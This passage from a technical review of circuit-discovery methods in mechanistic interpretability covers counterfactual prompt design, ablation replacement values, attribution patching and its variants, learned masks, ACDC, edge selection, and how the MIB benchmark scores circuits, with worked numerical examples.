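To answer an MCQA question, a model has to find the right option and then output its letter. If the counterfactual only moves the right option from second to fourth place, its letter also changes from B to D. A patch that makes the model answer D could have transferred either the position or the letter, and the researcher can't tell which.

Suppose instead that the counterfactual keeps the right option in second place but labels the options E, Z, F and L. A patch that carries the letter makes the model answer Z. A patch that carries the position has no effect, because the position is the same in both prompts. This comparison therefore isolates the components that output the letter and misses those that find the right option. Using numbers as labels works similarly, but it also picks up any components that determine whether the answer is a letter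 or a number.

Changing both at once separates the two steps. If the right option moves to fourth place and the labels are E, Z, F and L, the possible outcomes are all different:

| What the patched component carries | Answer after patching |
|---|---|
| Neither position nor letter | B |
| Position of the right option | D |
| Letter to output | L |

Even this version misses some of the model's computation. Both prompts ask about the same color, for example, so the comparison doesn't reveal components that only register which color the question asks for. In arithmetic, a poorly chosen counterfactual can also mislead a researcher about where a model stores the carried digit.

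### Four replacement values

Researchers who ablate a component also have to decide what to put in its place. The counterfactual activation is only one of the options.

| Ablation | Value inserted | Information that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a vector of zeros | none |
| Mean | the component's average over a set of prompts | what is constant across the set |
| Counterfactual | the component's value on the paired prompt | what the two prompts share |
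| Optimal | a constant trained to do the least damage | none about the particular prompt |

A relative of counterfactual ablation, resample ablation, takes the value from another prompt drawn at random.

Zero ablation is the simplest option because it requires no second prompt and no data, but it can put the model in a state it never reached in training. A component may add nearly the same large vector on every prompt, and later layers have learned to work with that vector present. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which zeroing 71–95% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 0.4% in every model with at least 410 million parameters. With mean ablation, the circuits had 14–68% accuracy.

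Zero ablation can still support a comparison. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed the circuit itself rather than the much larger remainder of the model, and compared the damage with the damage from zeroing a random set of the same size and composition. Zeroing either set causes some general disruption, so the difference between the two results is more informative than either result alone. Li and Subramani's conclusions also held with mean ablation.

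Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the chosen prompts. An average over IOI sentences preserves the grammar and the expectation of a name, whereas an average over general text would not. Mean ablation can also expose components that counterfactual ablation misses. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends it on the grounds that patching within pairs of prompts will not detect an essential activation that varies between pairs but not within them. The names in the first clause of the IOI sentences vary in this way. However, an average can be a value the component never produces. If a head outputs one vector for John and another for Mary, the mean is halfway between them, and later components may not respond to it as they would to a missing name.

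Counterfactual ablation avoids this for single components, because the component really produces each inserted value on a normal prompt. The combination of values can still be abnormal. When a researcher patches half of the relevant heads, some signal that John is repeated and others that Mary is, which doesn't happen on any real sentence. The method also needs pairs of prompts that match almost token for token, which are hard to construct for more general behavior.

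### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can harm a model's performance. It can delete the information that the component supplied. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing, and so make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put the model in a state that no training input produced. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model depends on the component, so they look for the replacement value that causes the least damage overall.

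Let g(a) be the average distance between the model's normal predictions and its predictions when the component always outputs the vector a. Optimal ablation uses the a that minimizes g. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the vector by gradient descent. Zero ablation causes damage g(0), and mean ablation causes damage g(mean). Resample ablation causes damage equal to the average of g over the values it inserts, which can't be lower than the minimum of g. The optimal constant therefore does no more damage than any of these three methods, and any extra damage they do must come from spoofing. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, where the inserted value depends on the prompt and can carry useful information about it.

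Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 Small on IOI. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11% of that under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. If their interpretation is right, most of the damage measured with these older methods came from something other than the loss of information. Damage under optimal ablation was 89% of that under counterfactual ablation, so the two methods gave similar results for single components, but the difference was larger for whole circuits. With 1,000 edges, the best circuits found under optimal ablation deviated from the full model 32% less than the best ones found under counterfactual ablation.

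The constants that cause the least damage can still put the model in an abnormal state, because training can produce a vector that the component never outputs, as long as the predictions stay close to the original model's. A constant can't carry information about which name is repeated, but it could raise the scores of all names and so do part of the removed components' work. The best constants also depend on which other components the researcher ablates, and retraining them for every candidate circuit is impractical in a search that tests one edge at a time.

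Using two replacement values can help to distinguish removing information from disrupting the model. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of the symbols B and C and measured how its preference between two answer words shifted as the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They zeroed sets of attention heads to see whether the shift disappeared. They also replaced the heads' outputs with their average outputs from the opposite count, to see whether the preference moved to where that count would put it. Zeroing can remove the shift just by breaking the model, but the second test requires a specific change. When all the Bs came first, a single head passed both tests. Zeroing it removed 91% of the shift, and replacing its output reproduced the shift with a score of 0.97 out of 1. When the Cs came first, even 12 heads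 reached only 66% and 0.76.

The choice of replacement value matters less when an experiment accounts for components that compensate for each other. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares ways of finding the backup heads in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit. It scores each ranking of heads by the probability that a real backup head is placed above a head that isn't one, so chance is 0.5. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with means. A ranking based on ablating heads jointly scored between 0.94 and 0.97, whether the replacement values were zero, mean, resampled or random.

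### Noise and probability in early patching studies

When Zhang and Nanda compared patching methods in 2023, many researchers added large random noise to the embedding of a key token (the vector that represents the token at the model's input) instead of using a counterfactual prompt. The noise removes the information in the token without requiring a matching prompt, but it also gives the model an input unlike any it has seen.

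On normal IOI prompts, the Name Mover Heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Swapping the name preserved this pattern, with the roles of the two names exchanged. With noise, the heads divided their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the original activations of the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the Name Mover Heads away from the wrong name. This recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. They took this as tentative evidence that noise damages the mechanism as well as removing information, and recommended replacing tokens wherever possible.

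Zhang and Nanda also tested how the choice of metric affects what patching finds. They restored one head at a time in a run on the swapped sentence and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Restoring a Negative Name Mover Head should make "Mary" less likely, but the probability of "Mary" on the swapped sentence was already only 0.03, so it could fall by at most 0.03. Detection required a drop of 0.027, and one of the two negative heads was missed because it caused a drop of only 0.022. When they replaced all three names, the probability was 0.0005, and they detected neither head with this metric. The logit difference has no lower bound, and they detected both heads with it using either counterfactual.

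### Published circuits under other tests

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) changed how they tested circuits that other researchers had published. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed used the same procedure.

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in terms of edges, but they got their score of 87% by replacing whole heads with their means, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, keeping the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%. Using resampled values instead of means lowered the score, as did ignoring token positions. Across these combinations, scores for the same circuit ranged from below 0%, where the circuit prefers the wrong name, to above 100%.

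Smaller choices also affected the score, which rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means and was higher for sentences that mention the subject first. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because their denominators were small.

A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays shows how the replacement value can change the task. The model, Pythia 2.8B, has to choose between football, baseball and basketball. With everything ablated to the mean, it was right about a third of the time, which is no better than chance. With values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, because those values pointed to the wrong sport. The published circuit also scored 0% in that test. Its discoverers only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the result does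 not refute their claim. But it shows that the components they identified can't outweigh a misleading signal from the rest of the model.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method is part of the definition of the task. Zero ablation requires the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Under mean ablation over similar sentences, the mean activations provide that context, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Neither circuit is wrong, but a faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which task the circuit is meant to perform.

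### Matching the search to the test

This dependence explains one of MIB's results. Mueller and colleagues tried a circuit-finding method with mean, optimal and counterfactual replacement values, and counterfactual values generally produced the best-scoring circuits. MIB's test gives every component outside the circuit its counterfactual value, so a search that uses counterfactual values estimates the effect of the same replacement that the test makes.

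A search based on mean ablation estimates the effect of replacing a component's activation with its average, but MIB's test replaces it with its counterfactual value. In the IOI sentences, components that carry the names in the first clause look important under mean ablation because their activations vary a lot across the data. If the counterfactual changes only the second mention of John, the test leaves their activations in the first clause intact whether or not they are in the circuit, so including them uses up edges without improving the score. The search can also rank a component too low if its average value is harmless but its counterfactual value pushes the model toward the wrong name. The advantage of counterfactual ablation in MIB is therefore partly due to the test using the same kind of ablation, and a different search might score best on a benchmark that used mean ablation.

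Miller and colleagues demonstrated the same effect in a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The only information the model uses from one of its edges is the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge, but resample ablation preserves it because positions are the same in every prompt, so the circuit doesn't need the edge. An earlier evaluation had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit but tested three search methods that used resampling, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the circuit that resampling requires, and made all three work with edges, each recovered that circuit perfectly.

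### Four counterfactuals in a protein model

These results leave open whether a different counterfactual reveals a different mechanism or only changes which components are included in the circuit. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues tested this in *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) by finding circuits under four counterfactuals and evaluating each circuit under the others. They studied ESM-3, a protein model whose tokens are amino acids. Their sequences contain a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with small differences. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model had to predict it, mainly from the other copy.

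All four counterfactuals leave the copy with the hidden amino acid alone and corrupt the other one:

- replacing every amino acid with the one that most readily substitutes for it in evolution;
- replacing half of them with the least likely substitutes;
- shuffling the segment;
- hiding the whole segment.

For each counterfactual, Pomerants and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of 85%. The likely substitutes gave the smallest circuits, and the other circuits contained most of the same components plus additional ones. The circuits were about as faithful when tested with a counterfactual other than the one used to find them. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of counterfactual affects a circuit's size more than the mechanism it captures. If so, the extra components mostly reflect a less efficient ranking of components, and a circuit's size alone is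 weak evidence of how much of the model a task requires.

Some of the overlap was expected, because these circuits include most of the model's MLP blocks whichever counterfactual is used. A comparison of individual neurons within the MLP blocks is more convincing. In the version of the task where the two copies differ slightly, the researchers identified 1.7% of all neurons as important. When they repeated the search with shuffled segments, they found 83% of these neurons again.

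However, all four counterfactuals destroy the repetition, which makes them more like the third name in IOI than the swapped name. A counterfactual closer to the swap would keep the repeated segment and change only the amino acid that the model has to copy. It would not reveal components that only detect the repetition, so it could produce a circuit with a different function. The agreement that Pomerants and colleagues found is between different ways of removing the same information, and does not extend to counterfactuals that remove different information.

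## How methods find a circuit

Once researchers have chosen the prompts, counterfactuals and replacement values, they need a method to determine which of the model's edges belong in the circuit. According to Arad and colleagues, the method usually first scores every component or edge for importance, then uses the scores to select a subset.

### Exact patching

The most direct way to score an edge from component u to component v is to patch it. The researcher replaces u's contribution to v's input with its counterfactual value, leaves v's other inputs alone, and records how far the logit difference falls. A negative score means the model does better without the edge.

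Each score takes a separate run of the model. GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, but it has 32,491 edges, partly because each head has three inputs (queries, keys and values). Patching every edge on 100 prompts would take more than 3 million runs. Mueller and colleagues therefore tried exact edge patching only on their two smallest pretrained models, and with fewer prompts than they used for other methods.

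### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate, which they call edge attribution patching (EAP). It relies on the backward pass, the calculation that developers use to train neural networks. A backward pass gives the gradient of the logit difference, which is the rate at which it would change if each number inside the model changed slightly. If that rate were constant, the effect of a larger change would be the size of the change times the rate. EAP therefore scores an edge as

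s(u, v) = (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v

Here a_u and a′_u are u's outputs on the original and counterfactual prompts, m is the logit difference, and ∂m/∂a_v is the gradient of m with respect to v's input on the original prompt. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. If the outputs differ by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

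Computing the formula for all the edges takes only one run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass. The estimates can be inaccurate, though, because the rate is usually not constant. On a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP scores and exact effects (R² = 0.27), and EAP overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. For the edges with the largest errors, the effect leveled off as the activation moved toward its counterfactual value, so the initial slope overestimated the total effect.

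### Flat gradients and integrated gradients

EAP can also miss an important edge completely. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 5 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The logit difference rises with this number until the number reaches 3.2, then stays constant.

| Number on the edge | Logit difference | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (counterfactual) | 0.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
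| 3 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 5 (original) | 3.2 | 0 |

Exact patching gives the edge a score of 3.2, because replacing 5 with 0 removes the whole logit difference. EAP uses only the slope at the original value. That slope is 0, so the EAP score is 5 × 0 = 0. Something similar can happen in a real model when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token and a slightly stronger signal makes no difference.

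*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna et al.) introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope over several points between the counterfactual and the original. With five steps, at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average slope is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.6. The score is 5 × 0.6 = 3.0, which is close to the true effect, and more steps would bring it closer.

With some measures, EAP gives every edge a score of 0 because the gradient is zero before any patching. One is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities for all possible next tokens are from the original model's. Before any patching, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. EAP-IG avoids this because it also takes gradients at intermediate points, where the divergence is above zero.

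There are two ways to choose the intermediate points. EAP-IG-inputs blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, in proportions from one-fifth original to fully original, and runs the model on each blend, so all the activations change together. EAP-IG-activations keeps the original prompt and sets the activations to values between their original and counterfactual ones. It must handle each layer separately, because a change in an early layer would also alter the later ones. With five steps on GPT-2 Small, it therefore takes about 60 runs per prompt, compared with 5 for EAP-IG-inputs.

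With enough steps, the activation version recovers the exact effect of patching a single component, but the input version does not, because activations inside the model need not change in a straight line when the embeddings do. This accuracy may matter less than it seems. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the input version found more faithful circuits than EAP on many tasks, even though its errors were only slightly smaller and its ranking of edges tended to agree less with the exact ranking than EAP's did. This may be because blending inputs changes many components at once, as does ablating everything outside the circuit in the faithfulness test.

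The number of steps also matters little. Hanna and colleagues used five but found that three would probably be enough. Averaging the gradients on the original and counterfactual prompts worked about as well as EAP-IG on five of six tasks. In the example above, that average is 0.5, which gives a score of 2.5.

Other variants change the path or the approximation. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe EAP-GP, which builds its path step by step from the model's gradients instead of following a straight line. It requires about twice as much computation as EAP-IG. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes.

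### RelP

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass, like EAP, but that pass treats the model's nonlinear steps differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) gives the rules for Llama. Three things are held constant at their values on the original prompt: the factor that rescales each vector before a layer uses it, the gate inside each MLP neuron that determines how much of a signal passes, and the attention weights. Where two changing quantities are multiplied together, each receives half of the gradient so that the method doesn't count their product twice.

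Holding the gate constant replaces the local slope with the ratio of output to input. If the rule applied to the example above, the ratio at the original value would be 3.2 / 5 = 0.64, and the score would be 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, which equals the true effect. The two are equal because the counterfactual value is 0. If it were 3, the true effect would be 0.2, but the rule would give 2 × 0.64 = 1.28.

*RelP* (2025) reports that the method approximates exact patching better than attribution patching does, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. However, its rules for Llama hold attention weights fixed, so no gradient passes through them. The method therefore gives a component no credit for changing where a later head attends, which is the main function of the S-Inhibition Heads on IOI.

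### Learned masks

Another family of methods uses training to choose which edges to keep. Each edge gets a mask value α between 0 and 1, and passes on α times its current activation plus (1 − α) times its counterfactual activation, so α = 1 leaves the edge intact and α = 0 ablates it. Training adjusts the mask values to keep the model's output close to the original. A penalty pushes as many mask values as possible toward 0, and a heavier penalty produces a smaller circuit.

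A half-open edge is useful in training because its mask can move gradually in either direction, but the finished circuit has to include or exclude each edge. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which Li and Janson proposed in their paper on optimal ablation, mixes the two. It keeps an estimate θ of the probability that an edge belongs in the circuit, and at each step it draws α at random:

| θ | Edge intact (α = 1) | Edge ablated (α = 0) | α drawn evenly between 0 and 1 |
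|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 85.5% | 5.5% | 9% |

In general, the last column is θ(1 − θ), so an edge gets intermediate values most often when its status is uncertain. After training, each edge's θ is used as its importance score. Edge pruning works similarly but draws its masks from the hard concrete distribution, which often produces values of exactly 0 or 1.

Masks take many edges into account at once, but they are slow to train and take up memory. Mueller and colleagues could not fit UGS for their larger models on an 80-gigabyte GPU. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) shortened the training by starting edge pruning from EAP-IG-inputs scores instead of from scratch. They also averaged the edge scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Their best results came from including the edge pruning run in this average.

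### Removing edges one by one

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the way researchers had worked backwards from the logits by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), does not rank the edges first. It starts from the full model and removes edges as follows:

1. Take the components in order from the output back to the input.
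2. For each edge into the current component, replace the edge's activation with its counterfactual value, while keeping all earlier removals in place.
3. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. When no component is left, the remaining edges are the circuit.

ACDC measures the effects of actual interventions, so it avoids EAP's approximation error. But it needs a run of the model for each candidate edge, and a researcher who wants a circuit of a different size has to choose a new τ and start again. Conmy and colleagues also found a case where the result depended on the order in which the algorithm tested the edges. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first to discard most of the edges, then running ACDC on the rest. On the Python task, this recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone.

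### Scoring without interventions

Information flow routes, a method that Mueller and colleagues include for comparison, scores an edge by how much of the receiving component's input comes from the sending component. It uses neither a counterfactual nor the model's answer. Suppose the receiving component's input is (3, 1), the sum of (3, 0) from one earlier component and (0, 1) from another. The method measures a vector's size by adding the absolute values of its entries, so the input has size 4. Removing the first contribution leaves a vector of size 1, so the first component accounts for 3 of the 4 units and its edge gets a score of 0.75. The other edge gets 0.25.

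A large contribution may be unrelated to the task. For example, a component that supplies general information about grammar may dominate the input to a later component without affecting which name the model chooses. The method is non-causal because it describes where signals come from but does not test how removing them changes the answer.

In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) also score components without gradients or patched runs of the whole model, but they do use the answer. They pass each of the two possible answers, such as "Mary" and "John", through the model on its own and subtract one resulting vector from the other to get a direction that separates the answers. They then run the original and counterfactual prompts and measure how much the change in each component's output from one prompt to the other points in that direction.

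This gives only a component's direct contribution to the answer. To include indirect contributions, Saurez and colleagues work backwards from the last layer and give each component credit for its share of the relevant input to later ones. For attention heads, they divide the credit among queries, keys and values by running the head with all eight combinations of original and counterfactual inputs. They ignore the effect of normalization and consider only the last token position. On IOI, considering only that position leaves out the Duplicate Token Heads, which operate at the second "John". Saurez and colleagues present the procedure as a test of their idea about answer directions, not as the best way to find circuits.

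### From scores to a circuit

Once every edge has a score, the simplest way to build a circuit with n edges is to take the n edges with the highest scores. However, these edges may not form a route from input to output. A component with no incoming edges in the circuit receives only counterfactual values, and one with no outgoing edges cannot affect the answer. The alternative is a greedy search that starts from the output. At each step, it adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit, so every selected edge has a route to the output.

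Neither procedure necessarily finds the best circuit. Suppose a model has two routes, one through component A and one through component B, and the circuit is limited to two edges.

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Input to A | 0.3 |
| A to output | 0.5 |
| Input to B | 0.9 |
| B to output | 0.2 |

Taking the two highest-scoring edges gives the edge from the input to B and the edge from A to the output, which don't connect. The greedy search first adds the edge from A to the output and then the edge from the input to A, for a total score of 0.8. The route through B has a higher total, 1.1, but the search misses it because the edge from B to the output scores low.

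Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, select the edges with the highest total score using integer linear programming, a standard technique for optimizing a set of yes-or-no choices under constraints. The circuit may have at most n edges, and every component in it except the input and the output must have a selected edge coming in and another going out. In the example, this method chooses the route through B.

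The program improved the total score far more than it improved faithfulness, which Nikankin and colleagues take as a sign that the scores don't match the edges' true importance. The program also treats a circuit's importance as the sum of its edges' scores, although the edges' effects may not be additive. It was too slow for the largest models. Mueller and colleagues use the simplest rule, taking the n highest scores, for every method except information flow routes. That method's scores are shares of one component's input, so they aren't comparable across components, and the method needs the greedy search.

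The researcher also has to decide how to rank negative scores. Ranking by signed score puts the Negative Name Mover Heads last, while ranking by absolute score puts them near the top. Mueller and colleagues use signed scores for CPR, which measures how well a circuit performs the task, and absolute scores for CMD, which measures how closely a circuit matches the full model's behavior.

According to Nikankin and colleagues, ranking edges by absolute score can select too many negative edges and make a circuit less faithful. They therefore reserve a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges. With 100 edges and a share of 0.6, they first take the 60 edges with the highest positive scores, then the 40 remaining edges with the largest absolute scores. The best share differed between models and tasks, so they had to tune it for each combination.

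Nikankin and colleagues also drop edges whose scores have an unstable sign. An edge can score positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, as 9.1% of GPT-2 Small's edges did on IOI. To find such edges, they use bootstrapping, drawing 10 new samples from the same training data with replacement. They score the edges on each sample and compute an interval that extends 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by √10 on either side of each edge's mean score. They drop an edge if its interval includes zero. For example, an edge with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an interval from −0.011 to 0.051, so they drop it.

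This filter is more lenient than it looks because it divides the standard deviation by √10. The standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Dividing it makes the interval narrower, and drawing more bootstrap samples would narrow it further without adding new prompts. An edge with a mean of 0.05 and the same standard deviation passes the filter, although its score would be negative in about one sample in six.

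### Joint effects and backup components

Even exact scores can mislead if they come from patching one edge or component at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example with two components, A and B, in which the full model's logit difference is 3.

| What the researcher patches | Logit difference if either is enough | Logit difference if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
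| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Scores from patching one component at a time can mislead when two components interact. If either component is enough to produce the logit difference, both score 0, so a method that ranks by these scores leaves both out and the circuit loses the whole logit difference. If both are necessary, each scores 3, for a total of 6, although patching them together removes only 3. Approximations such as EAP have the same problem and add their own errors.

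ACDC handles the first case better because it keeps earlier removals in place. It removes A without harming the behavior, then keeps B because removing both would destroy the behavior. The resulting circuit works but leaves out A, which does the same job as B in the full model. If ACDC had tested B first, it would have kept A instead.

Backup components, such as GPT-2 Small's Backup Name Mover Heads, are harder to find because they do little until another component fails. Patching every set of components would reveal all such interactions, but GPT-2 Small's 144 heads alone form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets.

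Patching an edge affects every path from input to output that uses it, so edge scores also combine the effects of different paths. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) proposed Isolating Path Effects (IPE), which scores whole paths instead. It changes the signals along one path, either removing the path's effect or replacing it with the effect it would have had on the counterfactual input, without disturbing other paths that share some of its edges. Testing every path is impossible because there are too many. In each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or none, and through the MLP block or past it, which makes 26¹², or nearly 10¹⁷, paths.

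### Learning from sets of components

Two methods from 2026 train a ranking on interventions that change many components together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, give each component a score that starts at 0 and repeat these steps:

1. Draw a random budget k between 1 and one less than the number of components.
2. Turn the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher values for higher scores.
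3. Run the model with each component's output blended between its current and counterfactual values, according to its mask value.
4. Adjust all the scores to bring the answer closer to the one for the original prompt.

In step 2, the method adds the same constant to every score and applies the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, the constant is about −1.1 and the mask values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, the constant is about 1.1 and the values are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises with the budget, but the order stays the same. One training run therefore produces circuits of all sizes, each contained in the next larger one.

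Older mask methods need a penalty to keep the circuit small, and usually a new run for each size. Arora and colleagues estimate that training masks at many sizes with the older methods they tested takes about 50 times as much compute as one run of their own method. They also prove that after a single step of simple gradient descent, their scores would on average equal a weighted form of integrated gradients, so only the later steps let the scores adjust to one another.

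The training goal affects which components rank highly. On MIB, Arora and colleagues maximize the logit difference, which favors leaving out components that lower it. This can raise faithfulness above 1, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for IOI. The random budgets also affect the ranking, because all budgets are equally likely and so only about one step in a hundred trains a circuit with less than 1% of the components.

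Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the opposite approach in their method, JuntaLearner. Matryoshka Attribution looks for components that can maintain the behavior when the method replaces everything else, and JuntaLearner looks for components whose replacement does the most damage. In their own experiments, the candidates are attention heads. Each has an inclusion score that starts at 0, and training repeats these steps:

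1. Add random noise to the scores and select the k highest-scoring heads.
2. Choose some of the heads downstream of this set at random, and pin them to their original values so that they cannot compensate.
3. Patch the selected heads with their counterfactual values and measure how far the logit difference falls.
4. Adjust the scores to make sets with larger effects more likely.

The set size k starts large, to pick up effects that appear only when several heads fail together. It then shrinks during training to separate the important heads from the others. The final ranking uses the gradients recorded during training, because training rescales each head's score separately, which distorts the scores' relative sizes. Researchers can also train on denoising instead of noising, or on a combination that requires a set to do well at both.

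Sampling sets and pinning heads deal with different kinds of redundancy. If A and B supply the same signal in the normal run, patching A has no effect even when B is pinned to its original value, because B still supplies the signal. Their importance shows only when a sampled set contains both. If B is a backup that is inactive in the normal run, pinning keeps it inactive, so patching A shows A's full effect. This is why the Name Mover Heads ranked above their backups in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' comparison.

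Pinning also changes what the score means. GPT-2 Small still chooses the right name when its Name Mover Heads are removed, so a high score with the backups pinned shows that these heads produce the answer in the normal run, not that the model depends on them. The pinned score is more informative about how the model normally produces its answer, but a researcher who wants to predict the effect of removing the heads should let the backups respond.

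## How MIB scores circuits and what the scores show

Once a method has ranked a model's edges, each cutoff in the ranking gives a different circuit. MIB scores the method on ten of these circuits together, with one score for each of the two goals that researchers have called faithfulness.

### Helping performance or matching the model

A circuit study can aim either to find what helps a model do a task or to reproduce the model's behavior, which Mueller and colleagues note includes its failures. Many studies have mixed these goals, for example by searching for every component with an effect, helpful or harmful, and then judging the circuit by how well it performs the task.

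GPT-2 Small's Negative Name Mover Heads make the right name less likely. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.0 and the fully ablated model's is 0. A circuit that includes these heads also reaches 3.0, so its faithfulness is 1.0. The same circuit without them reaches 3.6, so its faithfulness is 1.2. The second circuit performs the task better, but the first better describes what GPT-2 Small does.

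Mueller and colleagues regard both goals as valid and give each its own score. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds components that help the model perform the task, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely the circuits match the full model, and 0 is best. They suggest using CPR to study what promotes a behavior, and CMD to explain the whole algorithm behind it, including any unwanted behavior.

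### Ten circuit sizes

Let C_k be the circuit that a method selects when it may keep at most a share k of the model's edges. The two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and CMD is the area between that curve and the horizontal line at 1. A method does well on either score if even its small circuits recover the behavior. Using areas also means researchers don't have to choose a cutoff, which could determine which of two methods looks better.

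Computing the exact integrals would require a circuit of every possible size, so MIB approximates them using ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. It applies the trapezoidal rule, which connects neighboring points with straight lines. Between neighboring sizes a and b, the area under the curve is (b − a) × (f(C_a) + f(C_b)) / 2. CMD uses the same rule with |1 − f| in place of f. The circuit with 100% of the edges is the full model, so its faithfulness is always 1, and a method only has to supply the other nine circuits.

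Suppose a method finds nothing useful, so that f is 0 at every size up to 50% and 1 at 100%. Only the last interval adds to CPR, which is 0.5 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.25. For CMD, the distance from 1 stays at 1 between 0.1% and 50%, which adds 0.499, and then falls to 0 over the last interval, which adds 0.25. CMD is therefore 0.749.

These are almost exactly the scores of MIB's random baseline, for which Mueller and colleagues gave each edge a random score between −1 and 1 and averaged three runs. On IOI with GPT-2 Small, the baseline has a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Across all models and tasks, its CPR is between 0.25 and 0.32 and its CMD between 0.68 and 0.75. A method gets a CPR of about 0.25 just because the largest circuit is the whole model. It can only score clearly lower if its circuits do worse at some size than the fully ablated model. Information flow routes, the method that uses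 neither interventions nor the model's answer, scored clearly lower for Llama on IOI, with a CPR of 0.09.

### The weight of small circuits

The ten sizes are much closer together at the low end, so the trapezoidal rule gives them very different weights. CPR is the sum of the ten faithfulness values, each multiplied by the weight below.

| Circuit size | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 |
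| 0.5% | 0.004 |
| 1% | 0.0075 |
| 2% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0.25 |

The four smallest circuit sizes together have a weight of 0.014 in CPR. If one method recovers the model's whole performance with 0.1% of the edges and another recovers none of it until 2%, the first gains only 0.014 in CPR from those four sizes. The second can make up for this if its faithfulness is 0.035 higher at 50% of the edges. CMD applies the same weights to the distance between faithfulness and 1.

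In GPT-2 Small, 1% of the edges is about 325, which is already a lot for a person to interpret. The circuits that a researcher could hope to understand edge by edge therefore barely affect either score.

### Counting edges, components and neurons

Some methods select whole components or parts of them instead of edges. To compare these methods with the others, Mueller and colleagues convert every circuit into a weighted edge count:

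|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

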